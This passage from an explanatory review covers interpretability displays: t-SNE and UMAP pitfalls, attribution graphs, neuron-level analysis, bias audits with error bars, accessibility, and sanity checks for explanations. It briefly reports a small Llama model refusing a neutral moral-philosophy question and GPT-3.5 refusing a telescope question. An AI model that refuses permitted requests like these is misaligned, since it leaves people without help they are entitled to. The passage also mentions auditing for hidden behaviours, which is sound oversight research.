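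Distances between clusters are unreliable for a related reason. At a distance of $10\sigma$ the exponential is about $10^{-22}$, and at $20\sigma$ about $10^{-87}$. Both are practically zero, so almost nothing in the method makes it draw a cluster at $20\sigma$ further away than one at $10\sigma$. UMAP works from a network of nearest neighbours and has much the same weakness.

Wattenberg, Viégas and Johnson explained these problems in *How to Use t-SNE Effectively* (2016) and also warned that random noise can form apparent clusters. Jeon, Park and colleagues reviewed 114 papers for *Stop Misusing t-SNE and UMAP for Visual Analytics* (2025) and found that researchers still often misuse the maps to judge how clusters relate to one another. They blame a lack of discussion about what the methods are suited to.

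| What a reader might conclude from a t-SNE or UMAP map | Is it safe? |
|---|---|
| These two points are close neighbours | Often, but check the original distance |
| This group of points belongs together | Only if it reappears with other settings and in the original data |
| This cluster is more varied because it is bigger | No |
| These two clusters are more alike because they are closer | No |
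| The horizontal axis stands for something | No |

If a map puts a feature for a nationality next to one for crime, readers may take it as proof that the model is prejudiced. Before publishing the map, the designer should measure how similar the two features' directions are and test whether one feature affects the other. A map without such a pair would not prove that the model is free of prejudice.

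### Tracing one prediction

Maps and feature pages describe what a model can represent, but explaining a particular answer requires knowing which parts of the model contributed to it. To show this, *LM Transparency Tool* (Tufanov, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2024) draws the model as a network in which each point is the state of a token at one layer and the links are the model's operations.

The tool starts at the prediction and works backwards, keeping only links whose estimated contribution exceeds a threshold. Clicking on a link shows which attention head was mostly responsible for it. Clicking on a feed-forward block lists the neurons that contributed most, which may not be the most active ones. The user can also see the words that a state, head or neuron promotes.

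Tufanov and colleagues suggest using their tool to find components that amplify bias, or to check whether a model calculates an answer or has memorised it. Its method is about 100 times faster than switching components one by one, because it estimates their contributions instead of testing them. This speed makes the tool practical for models of up to 30 billion parameters, but the picture it produces remains a hypothesis. The picture also depends on the threshold users set, so a published screenshot should state that value.

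### Building an attribution graph

Attention heads and neurons can each do several things, so the links between them are hard to describe. Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic therefore draw graphs of features. They use one to explain why a model continues "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG".

They begin with a replacement model. A sparse autoencoder rewrites a state, but here the researchers want to rewrite a computation, so they use a transcoder, which reads the input of a feed-forward network and predicts its output. In their version, the cross-layer transcoder, a feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to that layer and every later one. If $a^{\ell'}$ holds the strengths of the features at layer $\ell'$, the predicted output at layer $\ell$ is

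$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell' \le \ell} W_{dec}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features. The researchers estimate that training a transcoder would take about 210 hours on a high-end processor for a model with 2 billion parameters, and about 3,800 hours for one with 9 billion.

For each prompt, the researchers add a correction for the errors the replacement's features make. They also hold the attention weights at their values from the original run. The corrected version gives exactly the same output as the original model because they built it to, so the match is not evidence that the two work in the same way.

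The graph has four kinds of nodes: the tokens of the prompt, the active features, the corrections (called error nodes) and the possible next tokens. An edge from a source $s$ to a target $t$ has the weight

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the strength of the source and $w_{s \to t}$ is how strongly the target responds to it. If one feature has a strength of 4 and a weight of 0.5, and another has a strength of 3 and a weight of −0.2, they contribute 2 and −0.6, for a total input of 1.4. Because attention is fixed, the incoming edges always add up in this simple way.

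About a hundred features or more are active at each token, and even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. Pruning removes the ones that matter least. The software takes the absolute sizes of the edges, scales them so that each node's inputs add up to one, and puts them in a matrix $A$. It then adds up paths of every length:

$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$$

$A^2$ covers paths of two steps, $A^3$ paths of three, and so on, so $B$ gives the total influence of each node on every other node, including the answer. By default, the software keeps the nodes responsible for about 80% of the influence on the answer. The next table shows how this setting changed the graph for another acronym. Completeness is the share of the important nodes' inputs that the graph accounts for, on a scale from 0 to 1.

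| Pruning threshold | Nodes left | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.90 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.80 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.70 | 27 | 0.58 |

People then group the remaining features by hand. In a diagram of how a model produces the acronym "DAG", the researchers put three features that responded to "Digital" in different cases and contexts into one box, because only the word's first letter mattered for the acronym. They tried to automate the grouping, but no method produced all the groups they needed. The finished diagram has three main paths, which run from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" through features for their first letters to features that promote "DAG".

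### What the graph leaves unexplained

The best replacement for an 18-layer research model, run without its corrections, chose the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The test used only prompts that the original got right with less than 80% confidence, so easy cases did not inflate the result. In Haiku, the largest transcoder had a reconstruction error of 21.7%.

The published diagrams explain less than the graphs behind them. Ameisen and colleagues deliberately did not measure how much a hand-drawn diagram accounts for, since it often leaves out uninteresting but necessary parts, such as features that mark a prompt as a maths problem. A reader who sees six boxes and arrows can't tell how much is missing. Researchers could at least give the completeness of the pruned graph in the caption and note that people chose the boxes.

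Sometimes the graph lacks the information needed to explain a response. When someone asked Haiku for malware in scrambled spelling, it refused, but nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace what had prompted the refusal. The graph also omits inactive features unless the researcher adds them. For example, Haiku has "can't answer" features that the name of a well-known person switches off, and explaining why it makes up an answer requires knowing why those features were inactive.

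Even the parts shown may simplify the model. For a prompt about Copenhagen and Denmark, a version with separate transcoders for each layer showed features for the city and the country reinforcing each other over several layers. The cross-layer version collapsed this chain into features at the first layer, which made it easier to read but may have hidden something the model does.

Interventions moderately supported the graphs. For the sum 36 + 59, reversing the features for the final 6 changed the answer from 95 to 98, as if the model had added 9 to 9. But reversing those for the final 9 gave 91, not the 92 expected by the same reasoning. Across many pairs of features, the influence shown in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of switching off one feature on the other. Predictions of an intervention's effects were fairly good one layer later but much worse after many layers.

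Neuronpedia reports that researchers from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind have replicated and extended the work, and it hosts a tool for making graphs.

### Adding attention

Holding the attention weights fixed created the most serious gap. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Haiku continues with "Sally". The original graph showed only that this output came from the earlier "Sally", not why the model attended to that word.

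In July 2025, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, filled in much of this. They split each attention score into contributions from pairs of features, the calculation that HeadVis later used. They also recorded how much each head contributed to each edge. If $v_s$ and $v_t$ are the directions of the two features, the contribution of head $h$ is

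$$a_s\, a_t\, \big(v_t^\top W_O^h W_V^h\, v_s\big)\, A^h_{ts}$$

where $A^h_{ts}$ is the attention from the target's position to the source's. In the Sally example, the relevant heads were looking for names in general and for the names of aunts and uncles in particular. When the researchers removed the aunt-or-uncle feature from what those heads could match, Haiku predicted common aunt names instead of "Sally".

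Kamath and colleagues also used the method to study how Haiku answers whether a banana is yellow. They found one set of heads that responded when the colour and the fruit matched, and another that responded when they clashed. Replacing some of the "yellow" in the input to those heads with "red" changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". They did not find clear evidence that Haiku first recalled the banana's colour and then compared it with the question, as might have been expected.

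These graphs use autoencoders on the residual stream instead of transcoders, because the alternatives gave larger errors. As a result, effects through the feed-forward networks no longer add up simply and may hold only for the prompt in question. For a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph showed heads attending to whichever option had a "correct answer" feature. It did not show how the model identified 1945 as correct, because error nodes obscured that step.

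### Reading neurons directly

All these displays depend on a trained dictionary that only approximates the model. Researchers accepted this because a single neuron often responds to unrelated things, a property called polysemanticity. Anthropic (2023) argued that the neuron is not a natural unit for human understanding. A popular explanation for polysemanticity was superposition, the idea that a model with more concepts than neurons spreads each concept over many neurons.

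In October 2026, Cammarata disputed this in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Cammarata works at the interpretability company Goodfire and helped find the original evidence for superposition. In preliminary audits of the open model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata counted each neuron's positive and negative activations separately and estimated that about 90% had one main job, another 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% remained unexplained.

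Whether a neuron has one job or several is partly a matter of judgement. One neuron at first responded only to the letters "iy". As training went on, it also began responding to "diy" and later to "do it yourself", where the two letters are not adjacent. Someone who saw only the first and last stages would call the neuron polysemantic. Cammarata admits that the percentages also depend on how many weak activations are included, and advises readers to treat them as a rough guide.

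Colleagues at Goodfire followed with more systematic tests and a public neuron atlas in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to only a few of its many small feed-forward networks. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of activations in those networks raised the model's prediction loss by only 2.9%. Given an AI agent's description of a neuron, a second model could tell passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Random text is an easy comparison, though, so a description that is too broad, such as "medicine" for a neuron that responds to kidney failure, could also do well.

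In a harder test, the researchers replaced a neuron's activity with values that a model had predicted from the neuron's description alone. For strong activations, this repaired 73% of what the researchers considered the repairable damage from switching the neuron off. The agents also wrote texts that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens, which suggests that the descriptions captured something the neurons respond to.

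The sparsity result looks less impressive in other models. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models needed when allowed the same 2.9% rise in loss. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number per token rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. Each neuron may be easy to describe, but nobody can read 286,000 descriptions for one token. Tigges and colleagues had also left untouched one network that handles every token. When that network is counted, their model kept about 18% of its active neurons, not 7.8%.

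The choice of text also matters, because labels that work on ordinary text may fail in novel situations. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) points out that people want interpretability partly to foresee problems in such situations.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Anthropic research fellows Shone and Dunlap (2026) study neurons by their outputs, using the Jacobian lens to read what a neuron adds to the residual stream. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B adds "John" both for John the Ripper, a program that cracks passwords, and for the Gospel writer John. The two inputs look unrelated, and the neuron's automatic label doesn't mention John.

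In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. This claim is narrower than Cammarata's, because a neuron could still contribute different concepts in different texts. They also found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers.

Neurons and features may both be useful. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, argues that models compress concepts in the residual stream but not in their neurons. If so, a dictionary of features would still help with the residual stream. For circuits, the evidence conflicts. Ameisen and colleagues (2025) found that transcoders gave much better results than neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that neurons were as sparse as autoencoder features, and that about 100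 neurons were enough to control the model's behaviour on one task. The two studies used different models and measures, so a team with an open model could reasonably try neurons first, which avoids having to train a dictionary.

The John neuron shows how neuron pages should change. A page should show the passages that activate a neuron alongside the words the neuron promotes in them, and keep positive and negative activations separate. If the neuron has several functions, the page should give examples of each, and it should state how strong an activation must be for the description to apply. The same layout would improve feature pages, because their labels are also usually based only on the text that activates the feature. Any published examples should also be checked for personal data.

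Another advantage of neurons is that a model keeps the same ones in the same places when it is adapted through further training. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that comparing neurons before and after this training helped an auditor discover hidden behaviours. A hospital could compare the two versions of a neuron's page to see what training on its records had changed. It should not rely on neurons alone to detect problems, however, because in the same work they detected harmful text better than a keyword search but usually less well than a classifier trained on labelled examples.

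## Displaying many outputs and checking them for unfair differences

To check whether its triage model treats women and men alike, a hospital can start by examining the model's answers rather than its neurons, but it will need many of them. A language model usually picks each token at random, weighted by probability, so the same prompt can produce different answers. If a model rates a message as urgent in 30% of runs, someone who runs it three times has a 34% chance of never seeing "urgent" (0.7³ = 0.343).

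People still draw conclusions from single answers. Reif and colleagues cite a study in which users abandoned a promising prompt after one failure, or stopped testing once they had seen the behaviour they wanted. By contrast, one of the 13 researchers Reif's team interviewed had recruited her husband and a graduate student to run prompts by hand hundreds of times.

### Lists, heatmaps and trees

The simplest comparison tool puts two lists of answers side by side. People were 10 percentage points more accurate at finding specific differences between two prompts with lists than with GROVE's graph of merged answers, but the graph was 12 points better for judging variety. The graph becomes hard to follow when answers are long or very different.

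Heatmaps can show more answers. Alnouri, Hinterreiter and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Fingerprints for LLM Generation Comparison*, give each answer a column and each topic, writing style or type of formatting a row. Software finds the topics by clustering similar sentences from all the answers. In one example, they asked a small Llama model a question about moral philosophy 100 times at each of three levels of politeness. The polite prompt always got an answer, but the rude one and, unexpectedly, the neutral one often led to refusals. In another, they told GPT-3.5 to answer a question about telescopes as "an African person". Some columns were almost empty because the model had refused to answer. The tool can also average the columns, but that would have shown those refusals only as a slightly paler row. A language model writes the topic labels, so users should read some of the sentences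 behind them.

A tree of a model's answers starts with the words they share and branches wherever the next word differs, which makes it a natural way to compare what the model writes about two groups.

### TreeTracer: hundreds of sentences in two trees

*Exposing the Unsaid* (Pelossi, Sevastjanova and colleagues, June 2026) presented TreeTracer, a tool for finding bias that a single answer would not show. The user writes a prompt with a gap, such as "[name] decided to work as", and chooses two lists of words to fill it. A language model or a database of concepts can suggest the lists, which the user can edit. In the published cases, each list had 15 words and the model being tested completed the prompt 15 times for each word, giving 225 sentences per list.

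The software keeps the first sentence of each answer, parses its grammar and groups sentences with similar structures. It draws only the most common groups, six in these cases, to keep the picture readable. A second language model sorts the nouns and adjectives into categories such as "Female Occupations". The software then merges sentences for as long as their words and categories match, and draws the result as a tree with thicker lines where the model was more confident.

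The most useful part is a check on words that are missing from one tree. A word can have a reasonable probability and still not turn up in the samples, so the software asks the model for the word's probability after both lists. Suppose list A contains "nurse" and "receptionist", list B contains "doctor" and "mechanic", and the next word might be "she". If the probabilities are 0.80 and 0.60 for list A and 0.15 and 0.05 for list B, the averages are 0.70 and 0.10. The split ratio is

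$$R = \frac{P_A}{P_A + P_B} = \frac{0.70}{0.70 + 0.10} = 0.875$$

Probabilities of 0.0007 and 0.0001 would also give a ratio of 0.875, but such a small difference would hardly ever affect an answer. A display should therefore show both probabilities alongside the ratio.

The height of each box in the tree is harder to defend. The software adds up the word's probability in all the sentences that reach that point, including those not drawn, but divides by only the number drawn. In the paper's example, 50 sentences contain "research" and the tree keeps five. If the model gave the word a probability of 0.2 each time, the formula would give 50 × 0.2 / 5 = 2, or 200%. The extra height is meant to show that sentences were omitted, but a label reading "45 sentences not shown" would be clearer.

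Pelossi and colleagues tried the tool on GPT-2 XL, an old model without safety training, and two versions of Apertus, a recent Swiss model.

| Prompt | Lists compared | Model | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| "After receiving their degree, [name] wants to become a" | Women's and men's names | Apertus 8B | Split almost even for "lawyer"; 59.3% towards men for "doctor" and 68.6% for "professional"; 60.2% towards women for "teacher" |
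| "The [nationality] person was known for" | Arab and Western nationalities | GPT-2 XL | Many Arab branches about extremism; 80.5% towards the Arab list for "religious" |
| "You are a [role]. Describe an ideal CEO." | Male and female roles, such as "husband" and "sister" | Apertus 70B | Vision and strategy for male roles, empathy and kindness for female ones |
| A question about curing a virus by swallowing a substance | Harmless and poisonous substances | Both | GPT-2 XL recommended both kinds; Apertus 70B gave cautious advice on the harmless ones and rejected the poisons |
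| "Where is [word] located?" | Cities and foods | Both | GPT-2 XL placed sushi at a park entrance; Apertus 70B explained where dishes came from |

The nationality case shows why the number of samples matters, because a single striking output could mislead readers. With "Belgian" in the gap, one sentence credited the person with the first working quantum computer and another mentioned links to a militant Salafist group.

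But some branches in TreeTracer rest on little more evidence than a single screenshot. The "nurse" branch for women's names came from eight sentences, the "professional" branch for men's names from five, and "musician" from one. The text gives no uncertainty intervals for any of them. The split ratios use the model's own probabilities rather than these counts, but they still depend on the 15 names in each list. Showing the probability for each name would reveal whether most of the names or only a few produced the gap.

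The category colours can also mislead. The second model has instructions to look for stereotypes first, which give "nurse" and "social worker" as examples of female occupations. It could therefore label "nurse" as female even after a man's name, so only a difference between the trees is evidence of bias.

Seven computer science students tried the tool in one-hour sessions and gave it 76.9 out of 100 on a standard usability questionnaire, where the average is 68. Pelossi and colleagues conclude that TreeTracer reduces mental effort and helps analysts detect bias. The students struggled with an older tool that showed the trees separately, but they all used that tool first, and the paper reports no test of whether they judged bias correctly with either one. Pelossi and colleagues acknowledge that the method takes a lot of computing, that the second model may add its own biases, and that higher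 temperatures break the sentences into groups of one. They did not test whether small changes elsewhere in the prompt would alter the results.

### What a chart of differences must show

Suppose the hospital's model turns down a request for a same-day appointment in 30% of runs with women's names and 20% with men's. For independent samples of size $n$ from each group, the usual 95% margin of error for the difference is

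$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n} + \frac{p_2(1-p_2)}{n}}$$

With 100 samples each, this is $1.96\sqrt{0.0021 + 0.0016}$, or about 12 percentage points.

| Samples per group | Difference | Margin | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 points | ±12 | −2 to 22 |
| 200 | 10 points | ±8 | 2 to 18 |
| 1,000 | 10 points | ±4 | 6 to 14 |

A bar chart without intervals would look the same in all three cases. One bar would be 50% taller than the other, and readers would probably conclude that the model turns women down 50% more often. With 100 samples, the data are compatible with anything from a small gap in the other direction to a 22-point gap against women, so they don't show whether the model is fair.

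Intervals on the separate bars can mislead in the opposite way, by overlapping even when the difference is statistically significant. With 200 samples, the intervals run from about 24% to 36% and from 14% to 26%, but the interval for the difference excludes zero. The chart should therefore show the difference with its own interval. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) noted that most question-and-answer tests of language models lacked error bars.

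Running one woman's name 1,000 times mostly reveals how the model treats that name. An audit needs many names and many cases, and pairing them makes it more precise. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, gave 14 models pairs of job applications that differed only in whether the name was typical of Black or White Americans. Each model judged 24,024 pairs. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, accepted only the White-sounding name in 953 pairs and only the Black-sounding one in 443. The other pairs got the same decision, so the gap is

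$$\frac{953 - 443}{24{,}024} = 2.12\%$$

The 95% interval runs from 1.82 to 2.43 percentage points. The researchers calculated it by repeatedly resampling whole job postings, because four pairs for the same posting are not independent evidence. All the later models showed either no clear gap or a gap of up to 3.01 points in favour of Black-sounding names. A chart labelled only "GPT" would hide this change between versions.

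A paired chart also needs a noise floor, which is how often a model changes its answer when the same prompt is rerun. If swapping the name alters 10% of answers and rerunning the prompt alters 9%, the name probably has little effect. Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, measured this floor while comparing treatment advice for patients of different races and sexes. None of the 1,386 comparisons in their larger study remained significant after they corrected for the number of tests. Without a correction, chance alone would produce about 69 "significant" results at the 5% level, and a chart of only those results would seem to show strong bias.

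Their result does not prove equal treatment. For decisions about opioids, their smaller study could not rule out differences of about 20 percentage points, so drawing the result as a row of zeros would be a mistake. The larger study did find a big difference between models and settings, with the same White male reference patient given a high opioid dose in 6% to 93% of responses.

Planting a known bias can show what an audit could have missed. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) did this in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, which tested five current models with 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage. None of their 36 planned comparisons between groups was statistically significant after correction. Their method measured a planted gap of 0.50 ranking positions as 0.48, but could not reliably detect gaps of 0.10 or less. Being listed first helped a candidate by 0.11 positions, about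 as much as any effect of race or gender they measured, so audits that use rankings need to rotate the order in which candidates are listed.

They also found two results that would have made misleading charts. The models ranked candidates as equal whenever their applications differed only in name, which would look like perfect fairness, but they did the same when only a hobby differed, and the instructions allowed ties. In a test of rewording, the gap between groups seemed to shift by 0.32, but the shift shrank to 0.01 once the researchers accounted for the groups having been given different applications.

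### One measure can hide another

Even a precise chart depends on what it measures. Suppose the hospital later learns which patients were truly urgent.

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 100 | 100 |
| Truly urgent | 40 | 20 |
| Rated urgent | 30 | 30 |
| Urgent patients caught | 28 of 40 (70%) | 18 of 20 (90%) |
| Urgent ratings that were right | 28 of 30 (93%) | 18 of 30 (60%) |

A chart of ratings would show that the model rates 30% of women and 30% of men as urgent, although it misses 12 urgent women and two urgent men. A chart of how often its urgent ratings are right would even suggest that it serves women better.

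More data will not make these measures agree. In each group,

$$\text{rated urgent} \times \text{right when urgent} = \text{truly urgent} \times \text{caught}$$

because both sides give the share of patients who are urgent and get an urgent rating. For women this is 0.30 × 0.93 = 0.40 × 0.70 = 0.28. If the groups differ in how many patients are truly urgent, the other three shares can't all be equal, unless the model catches nobody. The hospital has to choose, and since a missed emergency does the most harm here, the share caught should come first. The chart should name its measure in the title and give the others underneath. Otherwise it is easy to pick the flattering one, which is a form of fairwashing.

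Swapping names is another measure that needs no knowledge of the right answers, but it can miss a real inequality. If the model fails to recognise a symptom that women describe more often, replacing "Mary" with "Robert" will not change the rating.

Different kinds of output from the same model can also show different amounts of bias. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) made twelve versions of each of 2,484 résumés, varying the apparent gender and ethnic group but not the qualifications. Five models each acted as a junior and a senior recruiter, and in all ten combinations they estimated average salaries 0.98% to 2.82% higher for the male versions. The lists of recommended jobs leaned only slightly towards management for men. The written recommendations used warmer words for women and fewer words about drive or competence. A company that charted only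 the job lists would see little bias and miss the differences in salary and wording.

However, the male and female versions differed in more than names. The male ones used words such as "decisive" and the female ones words such as "empathetic", and the models' recommendations largely repeated this language. When both versions used the same descriptions, the male name, title and pronouns raised the salary estimate in three of four models acting as a regular recruiter, but in only one of four acting as a senior expert. The labels for ethnic groups also need care, because four models asked to identify the group recognised the Black, Arab, Asian and Hispanic versions nearly every time but the White ones in only 8% of answers. A chart axis should therefore describe the cue, such as "names and affiliations chosen to suggest a White applicant".

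### Unequal explanations

Explanations can also differ in quality between groups even when the model's decisions are equal. In *Gender Bias in Explainability*, Dhaini, Erdogan and colleagues (2025) compared input attributions for text about women and men, using six methods on five fairly small language models. They scored how well the attributions matched the model's behaviour, how stable they were and how simple they were. The scores differed significantly by gender in 72.4% of 5,040 combinations, compared with about 5% expected by chance. They call the difference considerable in 54.8%, but statisticians usually describe an effect at their threshold as small.

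The gaps were most common when the model's task was to identify gender, a task that makes gendered words unusually important. They persisted in models trained from scratch on perfectly balanced sentence pairs, so biased training data can't be the whole cause. A clinician could therefore see a heatmap that exposes the model's mistake for one patient and a misleading heatmap for another. Anyone who reports a quality score for heatmaps should break it down by group.

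*Mitigating Demographic Disparities in Explanation-Human Alignment via Rationale Regularization* (2026) measures unfairness as the largest gap between any two groups in how plausible their explanations are. Its training method narrowed the gap by aligning explanations with human reasons and suppressing demographic information. But plausible explanations can still be wrong about the model, so a small gap could mean that every group gets explanations that are equally convincing but wrong.

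Written explanations are harder to compare. Veldanda (2026), in *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models*, asked five models to justify the same decision for people whose descriptions differed only in a demographic detail, usually signalled by a name. Veldanda found "significant" disparities on all eight measures, including length, tone and reading level, across up to 400 pairs. But the test used absolute differences, which can't be negative, so ordinary variation between any two names would also count as significant. For example, if one explanation is ten words longer for a woman than for a man and the next is ten words shorter, the average difference is zero but the average absolute difference is ten.

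The signed differences are more informative and much less dramatic. Veldanda reports 25 of them, of which four were significant at the 5% level; chance alone would produce about one. Women received explanations that were 17 words longer on average, and Muslims received about 1.5 fewer distinct reasons than Christians. The finding about religion comes from only eight scenarios, and nobody asked readers whether the explanations were worse. Telling two of the models to be equally detailed for everyone did not significantly reduce the differences in length.

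This experiment used only English, and its measure of hedging relies on a list of English phrases, so it cannot show whether speakers of other languages get equally good explanations. They may not, because tokenizers trained mostly on English tend to split words in other languages into more pieces. Heatmaps then colour fragments of words, and word grids have fewer whole words to show. Adding up the scores for each word's pieces helps with heatmaps, but the hospital should also test its displays with patients who speak its other common languages.

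### Displays that more people can read

About one man in twelve and one woman in 200 have some form of colour blindness, most often difficulty telling red from green. A heatmap that uses these colours for "raised the risk" and "lowered the risk" can hide the most important distinction from some readers. Blue and orange are safer, and plus and minus signs show the distinction without colour. The Web Content Accessibility Guidelines, the usual international standard for websites, require that colour never be the only way to convey information. They also set a minimum contrast of 3 to 1 for the essential parts of a graphic and 4.5 to 1 for ordinary text.

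A screen reader, which turns a page into speech or braille, can't interpret a picture of a tree, so the page also needs a short text description of the main result and its uncertainty, and a labelled table of the data. The tree can become a nested list, with the number of answers on each branch. GROVE links its graph to a list of the original answers, which could help blind users too. Information that appears when a mouse hovers, as in TreeTracer's pop-up boxes, must also be available from a keyboard.

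Plain language matters just as much, because "Split ratio: 0.686" means little to most people. A clearer caption would be "The model was about twice as likely to continue with 'professional' after these 15 men's names as after these 15 women's names". For the hospital's first 100 samples, the caption could say "The model turned down women more often in this test, but the test was too small to tell whether it usually does".

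## Testing whether a display is true to the model

A display can be wrong about the model even when its caption is clear, accurate about the data and readable by everyone. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) calls an explanation plausible if it seems logical to its audience, and faithful if it represents what the model does. Readers can judge plausibility by looking, but researchers have to test faithfulness indirectly because nobody can observe a model's decision process. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that these tests rest on different assumptions and that their conclusions vary between tasks and models. It is therefore worth running several tests.

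### Six tests for any display

Before testing a display, its maker should write down what it is meant to show in a form that could turn out to be false. For example, a test could disprove "Deleting these four words lowers the probability of 'urgent' more than deleting four others," but not "This shows the model's reasoning."

| Test | What to do | Pass | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomisation | Scramble the model's weights and make the display again | The display changes completely | It looks much the same |
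| Deletion and insertion | Remove the highlighted parts of the input, then put them back | The score falls and recovers faster than with random parts | Random parts do as well |
| Intervention | Change the internal part that the display names | The output changes as predicted and little else does | Nothing changes, or everything does |
| Prediction | Use the display to predict the model's behaviour on new inputs | The predictions beat guesses made without it | They do not |
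| Simple baseline | Put a random or much cheaper alternative through the same tests | The display does clearly better | The alternative matches it |
| Stability | Repeat with another random seed or a trivial change to the input | The main result stays the same | It changes although the model's output does not |

The randomisation and intervention tests require access to the model's internals. For displays made from inputs and outputs, the other four tests require only the ability to query the model. The next table lists suggested ways to adapt the tests to each kind of display.

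| Display | Typical claim | Change to make | Baseline to beat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input heatmap | These words raised the score | Delete or replace the words | Random words |
| Word grid | The model uses "spider" here | Swap its direction for that of "ant" | The plain logit lens |
| Feature page | This feature responds to kidney failure | Switch the feature off | A random direction |
| Circuit graph | This path produced the answer | Switch off the path | Another path of the same size |
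| Chart of many outputs | The model treats two groups differently | Swap only the group | Rerunning the same prompt |

The baseline for word grids has already caught one problem, since the logit lens did better than the newer Jacobian lens on GPT-2.

### Scrambling the model

The randomisation test comes from work on image classifiers. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a classifier's trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output back, and redrew its heatmaps after each step. A network with random weights recognises nothing, so a heatmap that shows what the network relies on should lose its original pattern.

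Plain gradients and a method called GradCAM passed the test. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, produced nearly the same picture no matter how much of the model the researchers scrambled. Its maps looked like the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines shapes without using a trained model.

For Integrated Gradients, the rank correlation between the old and new attributions, taking their signs into account, fell to zero almost as soon as the scrambling began. Yet the outline of a bird remained visible after many layers had been scrambled, so a viewer would have thought the explanation had survived. The formula multiplies gradients by the input, so the bird shows through whatever the gradients are.

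In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels on images of handwritten digits and trained a classifier until it had memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels. Its heatmaps still traced the digits well enough for an analyst to take the maps seriously.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argued that the test's result depends on the images used. Its experiments used images with two objects, only one of which determined the label. This time guided backpropagation passed, because it highlighted the right object and its map for the trained network differed from its map for a random one. In a photograph of a single bird, there is probably little else for a heatmap to highlight. The same applies to text, so a hospital testing its heatmaps should include messages with several symptoms.

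### Readable features from random networks

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied a version of the same test to sparse autoencoders in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with scrambled weights. They sampled 100 features from each autoencoder. Llama 3.1 70B labelled the features and then tried to tell, from the label alone, whether highlighted tokens in a passage were the ones that activated the feature.

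The scores for trained and scrambled networks overlapped in the largest model and were further apart in the smallest models. Scores fell close to chance when the researchers gave a trained model fresh random noise in place of each word's vector, so the test could detect complete nonsense.

This is probably because a scrambled network still treats the same token in roughly the same way each time. One feature from an untrained network was active on the word "papers" in texts about sandpaper, student essays and vehicle documents. Its label described the concept of written documents, but the feature was only detecting a token. Heap and colleagues could distinguish trained networks from scrambled ones by measuring how many different tokens activated each feature. This number tended to grow in later layers of trained networks but stayed low in scrambled ones. A feature page should therefore list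 the distinct tokens behind its top examples.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, left the language model intact and deliberately impaired the autoencoder. They first tested four autoencoder designs on artificial activations made from 3,200 known features. All four explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the features and the best recovered 43%. Good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the right features.

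Researchers compared ordinary autoencoders with versions whose feature directions had to stay close to a random starting point, using activations from Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B. The restricted versions scored 0.87 for the accuracy of their labels, against 0.90 for the ordinary ones. They scored 0.69 against 0.72 at identifying a concept with a single feature, and 0.73 against 0.72 at editing facts with features.

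"Close to random" overstates how random the directions were, though. The rule allowed a cosine similarity as low as 0.8 with the starting direction, which is an angle of 37 degrees. That is enough for a direction to reach a similarity of 0.6 with something it was unrelated to at the start. When the researchers froze the directions completely, the variance explained fell from 0.85 to 0.58 and the editing score fell to about 0.6. Concept identification hardly got worse, probably because a dictionary of 73,728 random directions will contain a few that fit any concept by chance. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the usual measures, not a verdict on autoencoders.

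Harder tests do separate learned features from random ones. *SAE-Audit* (2026), which studies predictions about clinical trials, found that neurons and random directions are active on almost any text, so they easily respond to passages written to fit their labels. They still scored 36–66% on passages written for a different feature's label, while autoencoder features scored 2–4%. A label test needs these mismatched passages, because without them features that are always active will score well.

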